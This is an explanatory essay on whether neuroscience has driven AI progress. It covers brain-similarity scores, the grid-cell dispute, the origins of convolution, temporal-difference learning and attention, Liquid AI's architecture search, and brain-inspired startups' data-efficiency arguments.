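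The match followed the models' grasp of grammar much more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the match had levelled off. This may be because the language network mostly handles grammar, so better reasoning wouldn't make a model resemble it more. Better reasoning might make a model resemble other brain areas more closely, but AlKhamissi and colleagues leave that question to future work.

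AlKhamissi and colleagues compared how hard each word was for a language model to predict with how long 180 people took to read it. Early in training, models that matched reading times better also matched the brain better. This relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens, and in larger models it eventually reversed. They attribute this to models becoming better than people at predicting the next word. As a model learns to predict words that still slow people down, it gets better at its task but its predictions match human reading less well. In object recognition, by contrast, a network that makes fewer mistakes has so far tended to make more human-like ones.

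Brain-similarity scores should be interpreted cautiously. Untrained language models scored about half as high as trained ones, apparently because their design already combines information from several words. The trained models' raw scores on one dataset also fell by half when AlKhamissi and colleagues tested them on entirely new topics instead of new sentences from familiar topics.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with grammar. Trained language models predict activity in the brain's left hemisphere better than in the right. The paper reports that this difference emerges in OLMo-2 7B as the model learns grammar, and does not follow its progress in arithmetic or in matching nested brackets. The result also held for two Pythia models, and for OLMo-2 in French and Chinese. All of these models are far weaker than the leading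 chatbots of 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for those.

### Training networks to match the brain

Another way to compare the two standards is to make a network more brain-like and see whether it gets better at its task. Gokce and colleagues trained vision networks on brain recordings as well as on ImageNet. In one network, the average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks changed in the same directions. The effects are small, but they give no sign that resembling the brain more improves object recognition.

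In language the evidence points the other way. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to match the brain less while keeping their general ability to model language. They did worse on tests of linguistic competence than control models that kept their match to the brain. Models trained to match the brain more closely often beat the original models. This is good evidence that the information models share with the brain is useful for language. But the brain recordings come from people processing language, so removing the information that predicts them is likely to remove linguistic information too. The result therefore doesn't show that a model needs to process language as the brain does.

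### The grid-cell dispute

A network can also resemble the brain because of choices its designers made. The clearest case involves grid cells, neurons that fire whenever an animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice covering the floor. Several teams had trained networks on path integration, the task of tracking an animal's position from its speed and direction, and reported that grid-like units emerged. These results suggested that grid cells are the natural solution to path integration.

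In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task. Most learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to count.

Whether grid cells developed depended on the form in which the network had to output the position. They did not develop in networks that output coordinates, or in networks whose output units each responded to one place, with a response that faded smoothly with distance. Grid cells appeared when each output unit also had an inhibitory ring around its preferred place, and only for particular shapes of that ring.

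This happens because any pattern of activity across the floor is a sum of waves, and training favours the waves that are strongest in the required output. In a smooth bump, the strongest wave has zero frequency, which means uniform activity. Adding an inhibitory ring amounts to subtracting a second, wider bump. This removes the lowest frequencies, so the strongest wave now repeats across the floor at a definite spacing. The width that designers choose for the bump therefore also sets the spacing of the grid. Real animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings, but almost all of these networks produced only one spacing. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs vary in width and number of preferred places, as the brain's place cells do, the grids disappeared.

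In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) use much the same mathematics to defend the opposite view. In three quite different networks, they found that broad outputs without a ring produced square grids and that adding the ring produced irregular patterns. Hexagonal grids appeared when they also prevented activity or connections from being negative. They regard these constraints as simple and biologically plausible, and report that their trained networks fit real recordings better than hand-designed models.

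The two sides disagree mainly about whether the ring is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues say that place cells have no such ring. Sorscher and colleagues interpret the ring as grid cells exciting the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibiting their neighbours. Their theory is a useful account of when grids form, but the 11,000 networks are strong evidence that path integration alone does not produce grids. In a follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeat that researchers have to add grid tuning separately.

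The dispute also raises a problem for brain-prediction scores. Another team had reported that networks of this kind predicted recordings from the relevant part of a mouse's brain almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that such networks had few grid cells and only one grid spacing. They suggest that the score partly reflects how many independent ways a network's activity can vary. More variety gives the weighted sum more distinct signals to combine, whether or not the network works like the brain. They called their own evidence, a correlation across a handful of networks, preliminary, but they cite independent groups that found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing.

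### Convergence as a sign of a good idea

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, doubts that engineers can discover algorithms simply by studying the brain, but sees a weaker use for neuroscience. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, this suggests that the algorithm is on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. He says such convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient, but can help engineers choose between algorithms that score similarly on AI benchmarks.

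How much this evidence helps depends on how often neuroscientists also find it for bad algorithms. Suppose one algorithm in ten is good, and neuroscientists find signs of 60% of the good ones in the brain. If they also find signs of 5% of the bad ones, a match raises the chance that an algorithm is good from 10% to 57%. If they find signs of 30% of the bad ones, the chance rises only to 18%. The second case may be closer to reality, because neuroscientists often take their hypotheses from AI and then look for them in the brain. The grid-cell networks had the opposite problem, since their designers already knew what they wanted to find. Convergence is more convincing when a model predicts something that nobody has yet observed. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, older hand-designed models of grid cells did this by predicting that the relationships between cells would stay the same in different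 environments.

Brain-prediction scores are a poor way to look for convergence among the best networks. Gershman's heuristic would be most useful for choosing between designs that do about equally well on benchmarks, but very different designs also get similar brain scores with enough training. Benchmarks and brain scores rank networks similarly over much of the range, since networks that recognise objects badly or have not learned grammar usually predict the brain badly too. Near the top, researchers can't use brain scores to find the most capable network or accuracy to find the best model of the brain.

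## What the history of working AI systems shows

Engineers have borrowed ideas from brains and animals since the 1950s, and working systems now use some of those ideas. People who want more neuroscience in AI usually cite convolution, temporal-difference learning, experience replay and attention. Engineers changed the biological idea in each case, and their changes often account for much of the method's success.

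### Convolution and the weights that neurons do not share

In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that each respond to light in only one small part of the retina, the cell's receptive field. Light excites these "simple cells" in one region of the field and inhibits them in the region beside it, so many respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle. Hubel and Wiesel later described "complex cells", which respond to such an edge anywhere in a somewhat larger area, and suggested that each one combines input from many simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers modeled on simple and complex cells. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train the first practical convolutional network, which read handwritten digits.

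Fukushima copied the cortex's small receptive fields and alternating layers. Unlike in the cortex, all the units in a group in his network apply the same weights, each at a different place in the image. A 5 × 5 pixel filter fits into a 28 × 28 pixel image at 576 positions, so a group that covers the image has 576 units.

| How the 576 units connect to the image | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Each unit sees every pixel | 451,584 |
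| Each unit sees 25 pixels, with its own weights | 14,400 |
| Each unit sees 25 pixels, and all share the same weights | 25 |

Sharing also helps the network learn from fewer images, because every image trains the same filter at 576 places.

Gershman argues that Hubel and Wiesel's own recordings contradict shared weights. The receptive fields they measured in 1959 ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape and symmetry, and the cells differed in how they responded to motion and to each eye. In 1974 they reported that the fields grow with distance from the centre of gaze. The cortex does have roughly repeated structure, with cells tuned to each angle for every part of the visual field, so "contradict" is a little strong for the general idea. But reducing 14,400 weights to 25 requires exact copies.

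In Bartunov and colleagues' experiments, convolution lowered the ImageNet error of networks trained with backpropagation by 7.5 percentage points, which gives some idea of how much weight sharing helps. The improvement is large, but much of the networks' accuracy can still be credited to their layers and small receptive fields, which did come from the cortex. AlexNet also borrowed lateral inhibition, which turned out to be unnecessary.

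### Temporal-difference learning came before the dopamine findings

Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards, which often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Temporal-difference (TD) learning copes with the delay by keeping a value V for each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. When the learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates the prediction error

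δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

and adds α·δ to V(s). Here γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate.

Suppose a bell always comes before a light, and the light always comes before food, which is worth 1. All values start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. On the first trial, the food raises the light's value to 0.5. The bell's value stays at 0 because the light was still worth nothing when it came on. On the second trial, the light's new value raises the bell's value to 0.25 before the food arrives, because the learner corrects each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the outcome.

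Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed TD learning while working on both machine learning and animal conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues therefore credit the study of animals with contributing to it. Gershman thinks the contribution was small, and he compares two of Sutton and Barto's accounts of conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second used TD learning. If the animal data had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm by 1981. Between the two accounts, they worked out the structure of the engineering problem.

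This is a good argument that the data were not enough. It doesn't show that they were unnecessary, because Sutton and Barto might never have posed the problem in that form if they hadn't been thinking about animals.

The neuroscience came later, in 1997, when Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal something very like δ. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due. This drop matches the formula, in which a value of 1 followed by no reward gives δ = −1. Engineers supplied the algorithm for this explanation, which is one of the best that computational neuroscience has produced.

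### Replay and attention

Experience replay has a similar history. Hassabis and colleagues trace DQN's version to theories of the hippocampus, but Long-Ji Lin was already using experience replay in reinforcement learning in 1992. Two years later, Wilson and McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to do so again while it sleeps. Lin may have known older theories of memory, but he could not have taken the idea from this finding.

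DQN also replays stored experiences in random order, whereas the hippocampus often replays events in the order they happened. DQN uses random order because successive frames of a video game are almost identical, and a network that trains on them in sequence learns badly.

Attention is the hardest of the four to trace to the brain. In a transformer, each word produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The computer multiplies one word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adds up the results to determine how much the first word should draw on the second. A query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 0.5) give a score of 3 + 1 = 4. Both lists are activity and change with every sentence, whereas most operations in a network multiply activity by fixed weights. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls multiplying activity by activity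 "at best, an awkward mathematical operation to implement with neurons".

Hassabis and colleagues listed attention among neuroscience's contributions in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Attention in transformers and attention in animals share the general idea of selecting part of the input, but the transformer's calculation owes little to biology. Even Zador, a leading advocate of learning from the brain, described transformers as almost a counterexample in a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter.

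Some neuroscientists now want their field to borrow from AI. Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* that transformers are the best available computational model of language and reasoning, and that brain researchers have mostly neglected them.

### Which way the ideas flowed

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience "an important driver of progress" in AI. They changed "important" to "essential" in the 2023 journal version. They used this history to argue for more investment in research that joins the two fields.

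Gershman thinks that ideas have mostly moved into neuroscience from other fields, rather than out of it. Neuroscientists took their models of efficient coding from information theory, their models of how vision handles coarse and fine detail from Fourier analysis, and some of their models of memory from statistical mechanics. He argues that researchers can't find a computational principle in neural recordings unless they know what kind of structure to look for, and that this knowledge usually comes from another field. He accepts that inspiration is bound to be loose, but if any loose resemblance counts, saying that the brain inspired a design means very little.

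His argument fits TD learning better than convolution. Hubel and Wiesel had no theory that predicted simple cells, and Fukushima probably would not have arrived at the neocognitron without their recordings. He needed his own computational ideas to turn them into a network, but the recordings gave him information he could not have got from engineering.

Renato Duarte's citation analysis in The Transmitter, *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), suggests that neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, while AI mostly gets classical concepts from neuroscience. He describes the connection as real and growing but narrow, and says that the mechanisms of recent AI draw surprisingly little on neuroscience.

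According to one reply in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection, citation counts may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and we should also follow the people who carried ideas between the fields. That seems right, since an engineer who uses convolution today has no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel. But neuroscientists also have skills that have nothing to do with the brain, so a neuroscientist's move to an AI company is weak evidence that an idea moved too. According to another reply, many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. But as TD learning shows, a design can parallel the brain without having come from neuroscience.

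David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist at Stanford who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, is one of those people, and he co-signed the 2022 paper. The Transmitter's October 2026 interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, describes neuroscience and AI as diverging. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. The history supports this more modest claim better than it supports "essential driver".

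### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a harsher conclusion from the history of AI, arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so building in human knowledge looks like one of the few ways to improve a system. The knowledge helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it eventually works better. In chess, for example, programs that searched deeply beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

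Sutton's lesson counts against some of the brain-inspired features that researchers have tried. The fixed filters of a simulated V1, for example, are built-in knowledge, and more training data cannot improve them. But the lesson is about whether a method can make use of more computation, regardless of where the idea for it came from, so it does not rule out copying the brain. TD learning is a general method that improves with more computation, and Sutton developed it while thinking about animals.

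Convolution is an intermediate case. A convolutional network uses the same weights across an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The network therefore needs much less training data. Vision transformers treat an image as a sequence of patches and mostly drop this assumption. They tend to do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets and as well or better on very large ones. An inductive bias from biology can therefore be an advantage for decades and then matter less as data accumulate.

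### What Liquid AI's search kept

The company Liquid AI grew out of research on small networks inspired by the neurons of a worm, *C. elegans*. Its founders' early "liquid" units follow the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

where x is the unit's state, τ is its time constant when there is no input, A is a constant, and f is a number that a small network calculates from the unit's input and state. In a standard leaky unit, the state always fades at the same speed. Here the effective time constant is 1/(1/τ + f). If τ is 10 milliseconds, the time constant is 10 milliseconds when f is 0, but only 2 milliseconds when f is 0.4, so a strong input makes the unit both react and forget five times as fast. Real neurons do something similar, because active synapses open channels that let charge leak away faster. A later version, called CfC, replaces the slow step-by-step solution of the equation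 with a direct formula.

Liquid AI later considered these units for its language models, in an automated search for the best design for phones and laptops described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (Liquid AI, 2025). The options were CfC units, a liquid version of another recurrent layer, several other recent alternatives to attention, attention itself and short convolutions. The company trained candidate designs, scored them on more than 50 internal tests, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and a laptop processor.

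The search repeatedly selected short convolutions for most layers and ordinary attention for the rest. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers, six attention layers and no liquid units. Adding more elaborate recurrent layers did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use.

Each convolution layer calculates three lists of numbers for every token. It multiplies the first list by the second, mixes the result with the results for the two previous tokens, and multiplies the mixture by the third list. The lists depend on the input, so the layer can let information through or block it. A liquid unit's behaviour also changes with its input, and this is the only property the two clearly share. Engineers have used gates of this kind since the LSTM of the 1990s, and they didn't get the idea from a worm.

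This is unusually good evidence, because Liquid AI had a strong reason to want its liquid units to succeed. But it covers only small language models on ordinary processors, which run short convolutions very efficiently. The early liquid networks handled continuous signals, such as sensor readings, and may still be a good choice there. Liquid AI also found that the choice of measurements mattered much more than the choice of components available to the search. An earlier search had relied on perplexity and an estimate of memory use, which did not reliably predict how well a model would do real tasks or how fast it would run on a device.

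### What the success of transformers proves

The Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) reported in September 2026 that systems built on transformers could converse expertly on almost any topic, program entire applications, compose music and generate video, and had started to provide insights into long-standing mathematical problems. These systems did all this without dendrites, spikes, a connectome or a local learning rule, so none of these abilities requires close biological detail.

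It is much harder to draw conclusions from this about designs that nobody has tried at the same scale. Transformers have had years of tuning, most of the funding, and chips and software that suit them, so a rival design that was equally good in principle would look worse at first. Llion Jones, Sakana AI's chief technology officer and one of the transformer's inventors, argues that the strength of the current approach has stifled the kind of free research that produced it. The company does not expect to need a replica of the brain, but it thinks the brain's ability to learn continuously and from little data may be a clue to something current systems lack.

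Jones makes a reasonable point about incentives, although Sakana AI is also advertising a research group that looks for alternatives. Untried designs can also be bad ones. Liquid AI's search is one example of how a biologically inspired component fares when engineers test it fairly.

### Two current bets

Investors are now funding some of the alternatives. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory founded in late 2025, wants to train models with much less data and computation but has no product yet. It raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion early in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it raised another $1 billion in October.

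Aidan Smith, a co-founder who came from the brain-implant company Neuralink, treats the brain as evidence that other learning algorithms are possible, but the company does not plan to copy it. Its best-known practical work so far has even less to do with biology: it has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector, another co-founder, told Bloomberg that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be extremely valuable. That may well be true, but the gain would come from conventional engineering.

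Flourish, run by Thomas Reardon, takes the brain more literally and studies cortical tissue in search of a "core algorithm". Deutscher (2026) covered its funding in June in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. The company mainly wants to reduce energy use. One website cites a "ten times" result in its favour, from a network wired like a fly larva's brain, but that figure probably refers to accuracy at chess puzzles rather than energy use.

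Gershman's argument is a serious problem for this plan. Even a perfect map of a piece of cortex would not reveal its algorithm by itself, so Flourish would need some idea of what it was looking for. Researchers met this difficulty on a small scale in the fly studies. They had a complete wiring diagram and could show that it sometimes beat scrambled versions, but they couldn't say which property of the wiring was responsible. There may also be no single core algorithm to find. Hubel and Wiesel's work is the best precedent for Flourish's approach, and it took thirty years to get from their first recordings to a practical network.

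### The data-efficiency argument

The company Flapping Airplanes has the more interesting argument. *Taking Flight*, an account of the company by its investor Index Ventures, argues that people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, so there may be better ways of learning that no one has discovered yet.

Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20. Liquid AI trained its small models on 10 to 12 trillion tokens, which is at least 50,000 times as many words, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

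But it isn't obvious what to count. People also learn from what they see and touch, and a comment under the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a fair comparison would include a model's training images too. The commenter also says that the 40 million games AlphaZero played against itself to learn board games matter, even though one could argue that it needed only about a hundred to learn the rules and played the rest "in its head". Counting imagined practice doesn't make the machine look much more efficient, because a person playing a game every ten minutes without sleeping would need about 760 years to play that many.

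A language model also learns more than a person does. It learns dozens of languages, programming, law and medicine from the same text, which accounts for some of the extra data it uses.

The most important reply is that people do not start from nothing. Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that this structure lets animals learn so quickly. Evolution has in effect done much of the training in advance. On this view, comparing a child with a model that starts from random weights is misleading. A fairer comparison might be with a model that has finished its main training, which can often learn a new task from a handful of examples.

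Zador also pointed out that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. Naming the target of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 37 bits per synapse, because there are 100 billion neurons to choose from. The total is roughly 600,000 times as much information as the genome holds. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain.

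This weakens the reply as an objection to Flapping Airplanes. Whatever evolution supplied takes up less space than the weights of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, which occupy 5.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. So at least one compact starting point allows a learner to master a language from 150 million words of input. People also learn to read and to write computer programs. Evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either skill, although both build on older abilities such as vision and speech.

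Still, we can't infer how hard such rules are to find from the fact that they exist. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and enormous numbers of animals to arrive at those 750 megabytes, and the rules may work only in a growing brain attached to a body. A company might find a different set of rules much faster, or spend its billion dollars without finding one.

A method that needs less data may need more computation. In prospective configuration, for instance, a network learns more from each example in some tests, but it has to run dozens of settling steps before every update. That tradeoff would be excellent for a robot or a rare disease, where examples are scarce, but poor for a chatbot if text is plentiful and chips are scarce. Spector expects demand for AI to outpace the supply of both chips and data, so his company will have to report how much of each its models use.
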